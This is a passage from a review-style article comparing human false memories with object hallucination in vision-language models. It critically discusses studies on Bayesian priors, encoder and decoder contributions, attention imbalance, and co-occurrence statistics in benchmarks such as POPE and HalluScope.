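So far the false object has come from the person's own expectations, but other people can also supply it. In *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021) showed 20 older and 20 younger adults photographs of six household scenes, including a kitchen, a bedroom and a pantry, with about 21 objects in each. The participants then took turns recalling objects with an imaginary earlier participant, whose answers appeared on cards. For three of the scenes, the cards included two objects that were not in the photograph. One was an object that at least ten of 21 people in a pilot study had expected there, such as a pan in the kitchen. The other was an object that only one of them had named, such as a coffee maker.

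When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they reported more of these absent objects for scenes with false cards than for scenes with accurate ones, and they often claimed to remember the objects. The older adults remembered fewer real objects than the younger adults (31 percent against 45 percent) but did not adopt significantly more suggestions. Looking at each photograph for 60 seconds instead of 15 did not protect people from the suggestions.

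Participants falsely reported more expected objects than unexpected ones, but the data don't firmly support Carnero-Sierra and Menor's conclusion that expected objects spread more easily. The difference between expected and unexpected objects was not reliably larger after false cards than after accurate ones, so people may have added expected objects in both cases. Position may also have mattered, since the expected object always came fourth on the cards and the unexpected one sixth. None of the "unexpected" objects was strange; they included a pillow in the bedroom and a razor in the bathroom. The experiment shows that people adopt false suggestions about ordinary scenes, but it provides little evidence about suggestions that clash with a scene.

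Findings about false memories from suggestion may not apply to false memories from word lists. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* tested the same people on both and found that their word-list errors were unrelated to how much misleading information affected them.

### A changed answer or a changed memory?

If correct answers increase as false ones fall, that would suggest a warning improved memory rather than just making people reluctant to answer. Two studies of misleading information allow this comparison because their warnings came at different times.

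*Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* compared 21 people warned before the misleading information with 22 who received no warning. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) gave the warning after the misleading information. Their 309 participants watched four similar videos of undercover surveillance missions and then heard another agent's account of the first one. Some of the false details in the account were new, and others came from one of the other missions. The table shows the answers on a recognition test, without and with the warning.

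| Timing of the warning and type of false detail | Chose the false detail | Chose the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the misleading information | 52% → 29% | 37% → 59% |
| After it, entirely new detail | 25% → 16% | 56% → 61% |
| After it, detail from another mission | 17% → 16% | 58% → 63% |

The early warning led people to choose more correct details, which suggests that it changed what they stored. But it did not completely remove the effect of the misleading information. Warned people chose the same kind of wrong answer 29 percent of the time after a false suggestion, compared with 20 percent without one.

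The late warning reduced only how often people chose entirely new details. The small increases in correct answers were not statistically reliable. The warning also had no reliable effect when people recalled the mission in their own words or answered questions without options. Details from the other missions were especially hard to reject, because people had seen them and had to remember which video they came from. Warned participants were less overconfident, however. One supplementary analysis suggested that they rejected some true details that the other agent had repeated. This overcorrection would make sense if they had become suspicious of anything in the account.

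It is less clear how long the benefit of a warning lasts. Most word-list experiments test people in a single session, and *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review, found only one study that examined a warning across a delay.

### Explicit feedback

Direct feedback can correct even errors that people are sure about. In *Errors committed with high confidence are hypercorrected* (2001), Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence and then told them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to correct an error if they had been confident in it. This hypercorrection effect is the opposite of what we would expect if confidence made errors resist correction.

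One explanation is that surprise makes people pay more attention to the correction. Someone certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more surprised to learn that it is Canberra than someone who was guessing. Another explanation is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so the right answer may already be familiar. In support of the second explanation, Metcalfe and Finn (2011) found that people were more likely to get the answer right on a second try, before being told it, when they had been confident in their wrong first answer.

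The wrong answer can also return, since feedback can supply a better answer without erasing the old one. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested people on science questions either immediately after feedback or a week later. Hypercorrection occurred at both times, but people corrected fewer errors after a week. When they failed to correct an error at that point, they were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been confident in it.

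These experiments concern facts, and the feedback gave people a correct answer to learn in place of the wrong one. Feedback such as "There were no books" gives them no other object to remember, and it may work only while they remember the correction itself. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* shows what can happen when people forget a correction. Repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false helped them call it false immediately afterwards. Three days later, the more often they had heard the warning, the more likely they were to remember the claim as true.

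## How do learned object statistics override what a model sees?

Poor memory helps explain why people reported books that weren't in the office, but a model that reports a chair that isn't in a photograph still has the photograph in its input. Under the Bayesian rule used for the office example, the model's error could come from too strong an expectation or too little evidence from the image.

### Prior plus evidence

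When a user asks "Is there a chair in the image?", the model gives one probability to "yes" and another to "no". The logarithm of their ratio is the log odds of its answer, which Bayes' rule splits into two terms:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

This is the same rule in logarithms. The prior odds now come from the kind of scene and the other objects in it, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the image, rather than a memory, favours the object being present over its being absent. The sum can describe the model's answers even if the model doesn't compute it explicitly.

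In an invented example, a picture shows a table but no chair. Four in five pictures with a table also have a chair, so the prior odds of a chair are 4 to 1. The visual evidence that influences the answer favours the chair's absence by 3 to 1. The accompanying table compares the chair with an elephant, for which the visual evidence of absence is equally strong.

| Object | Prior odds | Log prior odds | Log likelihood ratio | Log posterior odds | Posterior odds | Answer |
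|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | −1.10 | 0.29 | 4 to 3 | yes |
| Elephant | 1 to 100 | −4.61 | −1.10 | −5.70 | 1 to 300 | no |

The model is wrong about the chair even though the evidence in the image correctly favored its absence. The model would answer "no" only if that evidence were stronger than 4 to 1.

Real models come fairly close to adding the two terms. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) writes a model's preference between two answers as its prior log odds plus one term for an accompanying text and one for the image. The ideal observer treats text and image as independent, so each shifts its log odds by the same amount whether it appears alone or with the other. As the title indicates, the models behave like biased versions of this observer. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) fitted a sum of image strength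 and prior to models' answers about pictures that conflict with common sense. The prior had a reliable effect in every version of the analysis except one, which used LLaVA-1.5. Letting the effect of the prior vary with the strength of the image hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that a clear image outweighs the prior without eliminating its effect.

A photograph that the model can see should provide evidence far stronger than 3 to 1. Much of the research on object hallucination is about where the model loses that evidence.

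### Does the encoder detect what the model gets wrong?

LLaVA-1.5 takes its vision encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for text, and the two vectors are close if the text matches the image. Researchers can therefore test the encoder without LLaVA's language decoder.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, collected POPE questions with random lures that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. They then used CLIP to judge whether each object was present, based on the similarity between the image and the text "A photo of a [object]". These judgments were correct in 83.01 percent of cases. They concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's language priors, not from the encoder.

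The paper's other scores weaken that conclusion. CLIP had a precision of 83.71 percent and a recall of 98.33 percent. If "present" is the positive class, these figures imply that about 82 percent of the questions were about objects in the image, so most of LLaVA's errors in this set were misses rather than hallucinations. The ordinary POPE scores in the same paper show the same pattern: LLaVA-1.5-7B missed 27 percent of present objects and said yes to only about 6 percent of absent ones.

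For the absent objects, CLIP was right only about 15 percent of the time. These were hard cases, because LLaVA had already gotten them wrong, but a program that always answered "present" would have scored 82 percent on the whole set. The experiment shows that the encoder often detects objects that the full model reports as absent. It provides little evidence about whether the encoder detects that a chair is missing, and the absent objects were chosen at random, so they seldom fit the scene.

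Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with those its language decoder gave without the image. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(y | image, question) × log [p(y | image, question) ÷ p(y | question)]

The sum runs over the possible next tokens y, and D is zero if the image changes nothing. D averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it did not, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. In one example, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B was given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and answered that there were seven, as it did without the picture. The image could have little influence because the encoder supplied little evidence or because the decoder failed to use the evidence it received.

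*Seeing is Believing* (2024) used CLIP's similarity scores to guide the wording of captions as the model wrote them. With the same encoder that LLaVA-1.5 contains, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image (CHAIRi) fell from 13.11 to 8.78 percent, and the share of captions with a false object fell from 44.67 to 32.80 percent. The encoder therefore held information about absent objects that the full model had not used.

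Researchers have also looked for this information further along in the model. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell whether an object was visible or hidden behind a mask. The probes' accuracy on image features was lowest deep in the decoder, at 94.92 percent, while the model's own answers were 80.79 percent accurate. Part of this gap may reflect where each draws the line between yes and no, which a probe learns from labelled examples. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identified neurons in the decoder whose activity differs when a word in the prompt refers to something absent from the image. Using that signal to revise the answers reduced hallucinations in several models.

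### What instruction tuning adds to the prior

The decoder's expectations come from training, and instruction tuning seems to strengthen them. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, followed LLaVA-1.5-7B through this stage. For each training answer y to an instruction x about an image v, they measured how much more probable the answer had become, with and without the image:

gain with image = log [p after tuning(y | x, v) ÷ p before tuning(y | x, v)]

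gain without image = log [p after tuning(y | x) ÷ p before tuning(y | x)]

Chen and Li call the second quantity language bias. During training the two gains rose almost together, which they take as strong evidence that the improvement came from text.

Subtracting one from the other makes the result easier to interpret:

gain with image − gain without image = change in log [p(y | x, v) ÷ p(y | x)]

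The ratio on the right is the factor by which seeing the image raises the probability of the answer. Suppose the image raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 before tuning, and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 afterwards. The factor is ten both times, so tuning has made the model much more likely to produce the answer but has not increased its use of the image.

Some of what the model learns from instruction tuning is harmless, such as how long an answer should be and how to phrase it, neither of which requires an image. The equal gains do not show that it specifically learned to expect chairs beside tables. Chen and Li also found little language bias after pretraining, but at that stage the model mostly produces short descriptive phrases.

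If language bias does harm, limiting it should help. Chen and Li added a small penalty for changes in the text-only probabilities and repeated the instruction tuning. The 7B model's score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,490 to 1,525, but the 13B model's rose only from 1,525 to 1,527. Most other scores improved slightly and a few fell. The mostly upward changes fit their explanation, but gains this small could have other causes.

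### Attention and the leaning towards yes

A model can also lean towards answering "yes" whatever object it is asked about. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, traced part of this tendency to attention, the weights each decoder layer uses to combine information from the tokens received so far. These weights add up to 1, and earlier studies had found that over 70 percent of the total often goes to system tokens, the fixed material that comes before the image, although these tokens carry little information about the question.

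Chan and colleagues removed this weight from the system tokens in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to the weight each already had. If the system tokens had 70 percent, the image 20 percent and the question 10 percent, the image would end up with 67 percent and the question with 33 percent.

On HallusionBench, a set of difficult questions about images, the yes-rate fell from 89.80 to 59.62 percent, closer to the correct rate of 42.17 percent. Removing the system attention without redistributing it made almost no difference. Giving all of it to the question raised accuracy from 45.64 to 58.04 percent, while giving it all to the image raised accuracy only to 51.52 percent. Too little attention to the image therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

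The change raised accuracy on POPE from 82.23 to 85.10 percent with co-occurring lures but lowered it from 90.40 to 88.70 percent with random ones. Since half of POPE's questions are about present objects, the published accuracies and yes-rates are enough to calculate hit and false-alarm rates, and from those, sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

| Lures and attention | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
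|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, original | 90% | 9% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Random, redistributed | 81% | 3% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Co-occurring, original | 90% | 26% | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Co-occurring, redistributed | 81% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The criterion moved by about half a standard deviation with both kinds of lure, while sensitivity rose only slightly, so the model mainly became less likely to answer yes. This helps when the lures fit the scene, because there are many false alarms to prevent, but with random lures the extra misses outweigh the false alarms prevented.

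Chan and colleagues instead suggest that attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse impression of the scene, which misleads it when an absent object would fit the scene. In support, they found that after the change, the internal representations of image and text became less alike and accuracy fell on MME, where many questions ask about a famous landmark or work of art and a coarse impression may be enough. Their main results come from one model and from one-word answers. The change had much less effect on other kinds of output, so their interpretation may not explain the oven in the kitchen caption.

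### When recognition comes too late

A model can also rely on stored knowledge because it recognises a picture more slowly than a word. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave seven open models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the same subject by name or with a picture. The models could answer from the statement or from facts learned in training. The researchers kept only cases in which a model could identify the subject and had learned the true fact.

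Most of the models relied on stored facts more often when they were given a picture. The size of the difference varied greatly with the model and the question.

| Model | Question | Stored fact, named | Stored fact, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35% | 56% |
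| Gemma-3-27B | Country of a building | 4% | 3% |

Answers about birth years hardly differed between names and pictures in any of the models. Size alone does not explain why Gemma-3-27B was an exception, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed a difference.

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing inside the decoder. Its early and middle layers add stored facts to the tokens that stand for the building or person. When the prompt contains a name, early attention to the contradicting statement suppresses this step. The decoder needs more layers to recognise a picture, so the suppression comes too late to stop it from adding the stored fact.

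To test this, they took the activations for the image tokens from a later layer, where the model had already recognised the picture, and inserted them into the first layer. The rate of stored answers fell close to the rate for names. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

In this experiment, the stored facts competed with a written statement, not with the image. The questions did not ask whether an object was present, and the stored answers were true. The study does show one way a model can recognise a picture correctly and still give an answer from memory that its input contradicts. A model might similarly recognise a kitchen, retrieve "oven" and fail to suppress it in time, but this has not been tested.

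### Why errors come late in a caption

Captioning gives learned expectations more chances to override the image, because the model has to keep finding things to mention. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) identified three main factors in object hallucination, which are co-occurrence, the model's uncertainty, and position, as false objects tend to appear late in the text. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score rose as the limit on caption length increased.

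One reason is that the image loses influence as the model writes its answer. Ren and colleagues measured the KL divergence between LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image at each of the first 13 tokens of its answers. It fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the 13th. This probably overstates the loss, because the text-only run also received the answer's earlier words, which already contained some of what the model had seen. The measurement also included many tokens that don't name objects.

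Caption length does not in itself cause models to name false objects. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, measured where false objects occurred in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. False objects appeared earlier when they cropped the images to about a third of their area. They also appeared earlier when the prompt included two sentences about the image and asked for further details, and earlier still with more sentences. In both cases the model had fewer real objects left to describe, and it seems to move on to doubtful ones once it has named those it recognises easily.

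Models tend to name the same absent objects even when the prompt changes. Zheng and colleagues gave each image five different prompts and found that objects appearing under only one of them made up about 30 percent of the false mentions. The rest appeared under at least two, so they depended on the image and not just on the wording.

The words already in the caption also change the prior. In another invented example, a caption has correctly named a refrigerator, the prior odds of a pan are 1 to 1, and the image favours its absence by 2 to 1. The posterior odds are 1 to 2, so the model leaves the pan out. If the caption already mentions an oven that isn't there, the prior odds of a pan might rise to 3 to 1. The same visual evidence then gives posterior odds of 3 to 2, so the model includes the pan.

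Models rely on earlier text in a conversation when they answer questions about an image. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) placed a false description of the image earlier in a conversation and found that models then answered questions about it less accurately. Uninformative text of similar length lowered accuracy only a little, and a correct description raised it a great deal.

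*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a training method called SENTINEL, looked at the same effect within individual captions. In captions of 300 COCO images, real objects became rarer and false ones more common as the text went on. Both declined together only in about the last tenth of the text, because captions tend to end with remarks about atmosphere.

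The researchers then intervened in the second sentence. They had the model write five candidates, checked the objects in each with a separate object detector, and kept one without false objects. The model wrote the rest of the caption as usual. Later sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones than those in captions without the intervention. Intervening only in the third sentence had a similar effect.

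This is good evidence that one error makes others more likely, since the researchers changed only one sentence and left the later ones alone. But they compared the result with the model's ordinary output, not with a sentence picked at random from the five candidates. Some of the benefit could therefore come from choosing a different sentence, or from real objects in the chosen sentence that improved the rest of the caption.

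Peng and colleagues also applied the filter to every sentence. On Object HalBench, a test that uses detailed descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a false object fell from 52.7 to 33.5 percent. This result cannot show how errors spread, because the filter also removed later errors directly. A third of the responses still contained false objects, even though a detector had checked each sentence.

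### When the encoder is at fault

Other researchers trace the problem to an earlier stage, the encoder. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP images with 28 captions each, only one of them correct. GPT-4 had produced the other 27 by adding absent objects to the correct caption, removing real ones or changing details. CLIP ViT-L/14, a version widely used in vision-language models, picked the correct caption 19.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for random guessing.

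Liu and colleagues blame CLIP's training. CLIP learned to tell an image's caption from the captions of other images, which usually describe something different, so it could usually succeed without detecting a single missing object. Training on altered captions raised a smaller version's accuracy from 14.3 to 82.5 percent. When they rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 with a retrained encoder, its score on one hallucination test rose from 80.2 to 83.2.

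The change in LLaVA was small compared with the change in CLIP, and Oh and Hwang (2025) suggest why in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*. Without retraining CLIP, they scored each noun in a caption separately as well as the whole sentence, and accuracy on the COCO images rose from 22.6 to 62.2 percent. So much of the earlier failure came from compressing a whole sentence into one vector, which LLaVA does not do. Retrained encoders still did better, at 84 percent or more, so the scoring method does not explain all of the failure.

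In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the decoder by replacing the image with a written list of the objects in it. LLaVA-7B's decoder answered at least 99.67 percent of POPE questions correctly for every kind of lure, compared with 85 to 87 percent when the model used the image. They concluded that the main problem lies in the encoder or the connector.

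The result shows that strong evidence can override the decoder's learned priors, but the decoder may still have them. A complete list of objects that doesn't include a chair is almost conclusive evidence that there is no chair. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favor of a chair, evidence of 1,000 to 1 against it still makes "no chair" the more likely answer, but evidence of only 3 to 1 does not.

Their comparison of lures suggests that the errors arise in the later stages. LLaVA-13B's accuracy fell from 91.33 percent with random lures to 84.33 percent with co-occurring ones. CLIP alone scored 83.33 percent with random lures and 86.00 percent with co-occurring ones, so its accuracy did not fall when the lures suited the scene. However, the CLIP and LLaVA tests differed in form, and LLaVA-7B's accuracy fell by only about two points.

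The connector also seems to contribute. Classifiers performed almost equally well on the image features just before and just after it, so it loses little information. But its output had almost no similarity to the vectors for the words of a matching caption. The decoder gets the information in a form unlike text, which would fit the slow recognition that Paraselli and colleagues found in other models.

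Sometimes the error is already present in the image tokens. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench in it. A probe showed a high probability of "bench" at some of LLaVA's image tokens before the model had generated any text, and the caption then mentioned a bench. This is a single example, but in such a case even a decoder that used the image tokens perfectly would get the answer wrong.

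The encoder is the better explanation for an error when neither the encoder alone nor a probe can detect that the object is absent. If they can detect this but the model still reports the object, or if the error appears only after certain words, the decoder is the better explanation. Both can also contribute to the same error. If the encoder supplies no evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer depends entirely on the prior, which favours the chair and rules out the elephant. A weak encoder can therefore explain why the model makes an error, while the prior explains why the object it names is plausible.

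How often each happens is less certain. *MissingBench-Verified*, a 2026 test of whether models detect that an essential part of an object has been edited out of a photograph, cites an estimate by Veikherman et al. (2026) that in most errors by two open models, the model had encoded the visual evidence but not used it. *MissingBench-Verified* found that nine deployed models detected the missing part in only 40 to 70 percent of cases, although they were right about 94 to 100 percent of the unedited photographs.

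## Which hallucinations can be predicted from training statistics?

If a model reports a chair because its training pictures usually showed chairs beside tables, it should be possible to predict the error just by counting the objects in those pictures. Deese made such predictions for word lists, using the strength of association between words. Several researchers have counted objects in public image collections and compared the counts with models' errors.

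### Measuring which objects go together

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = log2 [p(a and b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose that of 10,000 images, 2,000 have a table, 2,500 have a chair and 1,500 have both. If tables and chairs were unrelated, they would share only 500 images. Therefore:

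PMI = log2 [0.15 ÷ (0.20 × 0.25)] = log2 3 ≈ 1.58

A PMI of zero means the objects are unrelated, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often than by chance. To choose a lure for a picture with a table, an experimenter can rank the absent objects by their PMI with "table". The other counts in this table are also invented.

| Absent object | Images with it | Images with it and a table | PMI with "table" | Share of table images that have it |
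|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 200 | 160 | 2.00 | 8% |
| Chair | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1.58 | 75% |
| Person | 5,000 | 1,100 | 0.14 | 55% |
| Elephant | 200 | 2 | −4.32 | 0.1% |

PMI puts the wine glass first because wine glasses seldom appear without a table. But a model that wants to guess well should add a chair, since three in four pictures with a table have one. The last column is the prior in the Bayesian rule, and PMI is only part of it:

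p(chair given table) = p(chair) × 2^PMI = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

How strongly a table predicts a chair in the same image depends on how common chairs are overall and on how much a table raises their chances. POPE's adversarial lures are absent objects chosen by how often they appear in images with the objects present. These raw counts combine both factors, so they favour common objects such as people. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures only how much one object raises the chances of another.

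### Do false objects follow the counts?

In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues traced a captioning model's mention of a fork that wasn't in the image to the earlier words in the caption. In 2023 Li and colleagues used object counts to find that vision-language models tend to add objects that are common in the training data or often appear with the objects in the picture.

Later studies measured the second tendency. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, asked LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl to briefly describe 2,000 COCO images. In 20 percent of cases for LLaVA and 16 percent for mPLUG-Owl, the false object was the one that appeared most often in the training data with something the caption had already named. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting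 Hallucinations*, reported higher figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of its false objects, 98 percent co-occur with correctly named ones, 25.9 percent are the most frequent co-occurring object, and 67.9 percent are among the five most frequent.

The 98 percent figure means little without a base rate, which is the same percentage for absent objects that the model did not report. COCO has only 80 kinds of object and tens of thousands of training images, so most pairs appear together in at least one image. If 97 percent of the unreported objects also co-occur in training with something in the picture, co-occurrence barely helps predict which absent objects the model will report.

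Lu and colleagues' other two figures, 25.9 and 67.9 percent, are more informative because a rough calculation puts both well above chance. A picture with five kinds of object leaves 75 kinds absent. If the whole picture has one list of associates, an absent object picked at random has a 1.3 percent chance of being first on it and a 6.7 percent chance of being in the top five. If each of the five objects has its own list, the chances of being first or in the top five on at least one of them rise to at most 7 and 33 percent.

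Some of that excess may simply reflect how common certain objects are. People appear in so many photographs that "person" often occurs alongside almost every other object. Always naming the most common absent object, whatever else the picture shows, would therefore often yield the top associate. The fair comparison is with absent objects that are equally common but fit the picture less well.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) selected pictures that had a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and found that a model frequently reported these three objects anyway. To attribute these errors to the table, we would also need to know how often the model reports the same objects when there is no table. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted the tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by how much they depended on the image. False objects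 were more frequent in and around the tokens that hardly depended on the image, and often formed common pairs.

### Choosing lures by PMI

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built the HalluScope benchmark to separate errors of vision from errors of expectation. They selected a varied set of COCO photographs and listed the objects in each. For each absent object, they added up its PMI with every object in the picture, and they used the absent object with the highest total as the consistent lure. They chose a second absent object at random for comparison. Each picture comes with four questions, shown here for a photograph of a baseball game.

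| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present object | Does the image contain a baseball bat? | Yes |
| Random absent object | Is a statue present in the image? | No |
| Consistent lure | Does the image contain a baseball cap? | No |
| Presupposed lure | What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter? | There is no cap |

The benchmark has two subsets of 3,000 images each. The candidate objects come from COCO's annotations in one subset and from Florence-2, an object detector that recognises more kinds of object, in the other. All four models did much better on present and random objects than on consistent lures.

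| Model | Present and random objects, COCO subset | Consistent lures, COCO subset | Drop, COCO subset | Drop, Florence subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.0% | 54.6% | 38.4 points | 28.6 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.4% | 64.9% | 31.5 points | 21.1 points |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.5% | 61.2% | 30.3 points | 27.5 points |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.2% | 86.8% | 8.4 points | 10.9 points |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that learned co-occurrence causes these errors more than poor vision does. The drop is strong evidence that scene fit matters, because the picture is the same for every question. But a lure that fits the scene can also be harder to rule out by eye. For example, a batting helmet looks more like a baseball cap than like a statue. The benchmark uses only the top-ranked lure, so it cannot show whether errors rise steadily with PMI.

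The comparison also resembles the one Hollingworth and Henderson criticised in the 1982 scene experiment. HalluScope's present object is the one with the highest PMI with the lure, so it usually fits the scene too. HalluScope has no questions about present objects that fit badly, such as a statue that really is at the baseball game. Without them, we cannot tell whether models see fitting objects less accurately or just tend to say yes to them.

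Models made even more errors on the fourth question. Khayatan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it denied that the object was there. Qwen2-VL-7B did so 59.3 percent of the time on the COCO subset and Molmo-7B-D 29.1 percent. Across models and subsets, accuracy was 36 to 87 percentage points lower than on present and random objects.

Some of the extra error comes from the question's wording. A model asked about the logo on a cap has to point out that there is no cap, just as people have to correct the statement about Moses and the Ark. HalluScope never asks questions that presuppose a random absent object, such as what the statue is made of when there is no statue, so its results cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the object's plausibility. Khayatan and colleagues also used preference training to teach models to reject questions that presuppose absent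 objects.

### Common objects and rare ones

An object's overall frequency can produce what looks like a co-occurrence effect. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) studied models that answer questions about 3D scans of rooms. It measured how likely each object was to be present given another object in the room, and found that models falsely reported the likelier objects more often. Examples include floors, walls and doors. Nearly every room has a floor, whatever furniture is in it, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a floor and a bed or desk is close to zero. In these cases, an object's overall frequency would predict the errors about as well as its co-occurrence with other objects.

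In other tests, rare objects cause more errors. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for photographs that lead a model to answer yes to "Can you see a [object] in this image?" when the object is absent. They covered 380 kinds of object and three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

In the first method, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that did not contain the object but were likely to make the vision-language model report it. In the second, a program repeatedly adjusted a generated picture until the vision-language model reported the object but a separate object detector did not. With both methods, the researchers then searched a web collection of about five billion images for similar real photographs. They kept those in which the model reported the object but the detector did not, and searched for more like them. This produced over 950,000 images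 in more than 19,000 groups.

The searches found the most misleading images for objects that are very rare in OpenImages, a large annotated image collection, and fewer for common ones. This is compatible with the finding that models add common objects, because the tasks differ. When a model writes a caption, it generates the object names itself, and common ones come up more easily. In a yes/no question, the experimenter supplies the name, and a model trained on few images of ptarmigans may not have learned what counts as evidence against one.

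### Errors that object counts miss

The first of Augustin and colleagues' methods is a kind of prediction, because the language model wrote its descriptions without any information about the model under test. The associations this method found were sensible. PaliGemma reported fireboats in pictures of water cannon and Baumkuchen, a German layer cake, in Christmas scenes.

The second method found 221,700 images for PaliGemma, compared with 99,300 for the first, and many of them show unexpected associations. PaliGemma reported sausages in pictures of baobab trees, hockey pucks in pictures of stacked oranges and leopards in pictures of beads. Some of these errors look like visual confusions, while others may come from words with two meanings. One LLaVA-NeXT model reported beehives in portraits of women, perhaps because a beehive is also a hairstyle, and PaliGemma reported ptarmigans on mountainsides,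 several of which are named after the bird. Counts of objects in photographs would not predict either error, although counts of words in captions might.

We cannot estimate from these numbers what share of all errors is predictable, because the search collects only failures. Many of the failures are also specific to one model. Of the images that the second method found for PaliGemma, 43 percent also fooled the Vicuna-based LLaVA-NeXT, but only 15 percent fooled Qwen2-VL-72B. Still, a test limited to COCO's 80 kinds of object can miss many failures. PaliGemma 2 correctly denied 97.3 percent of the absent objects in POPE, but only 40.9 percent of those in a benchmark that Augustin and colleagues made from 1,341 of their images.

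*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) attributes 80 percent of false objects to visual bias and 8.6 percent to language priors. In one of its examples, a model reports a television while attending to a microwave, whose glass panel and white frame look like a television. The researchers added enough noise to the images to remove most of their content. Four in five false objects then disappeared from the answers, and the researchers counted these as visual errors. Of the remaining fifth, 43 percent also survived the paper's correction method, which blanks out the image tokens linked to a false object. The researchers counted these as language errors, which gives the 8.6 percent figure (0.20 × 0.43).

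But noise hides the table as well as whatever looked like a chair. A model that adds a chair because it has recognised a table will stop adding it once it can no longer detect the table. The 80 percent therefore includes both co-occurrence errors and vision errors, and the true split could be very different.

Similar objects also cause errors when a model has to compare two pictures. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, arranged household objects in new photographs and computer-generated scenes, so that no model could have seen the images in training. In each of the roughly 10,500 items in their benchmark, Common-O, a model sees two pictures of three to seven objects each and has to identify which objects are in both. The 13 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, were 65 to 85 percent accurate when asked whether an object was in a single picture, but none got more than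 about 35 percent of the comparisons exactly right. In a harder version with 8 to 16 objects per picture, none got much above 1 percent.

Accuracy was lower when the shared objects had similar meanings, as measured by a language model's representations of their names. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.41. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models rely on objects that appeared together in training, but they did not count how often this happened in any training data. Similar objects, such as a basketball and a volleyball, need not often appear in the same picture. The benchmark also counts an object as a hallucination if it is in only one of the two pictures, so some of its "hallucinations" are real objects that the model failed to keep track of.

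Language priors may predict errors about some properties better than others. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) tested models from three families with questions about the colour, material and state of objects. The models' priors predicted false reports of colour but not of material, and the paper concludes that priors do not drive such errors in general.

### Position in the caption

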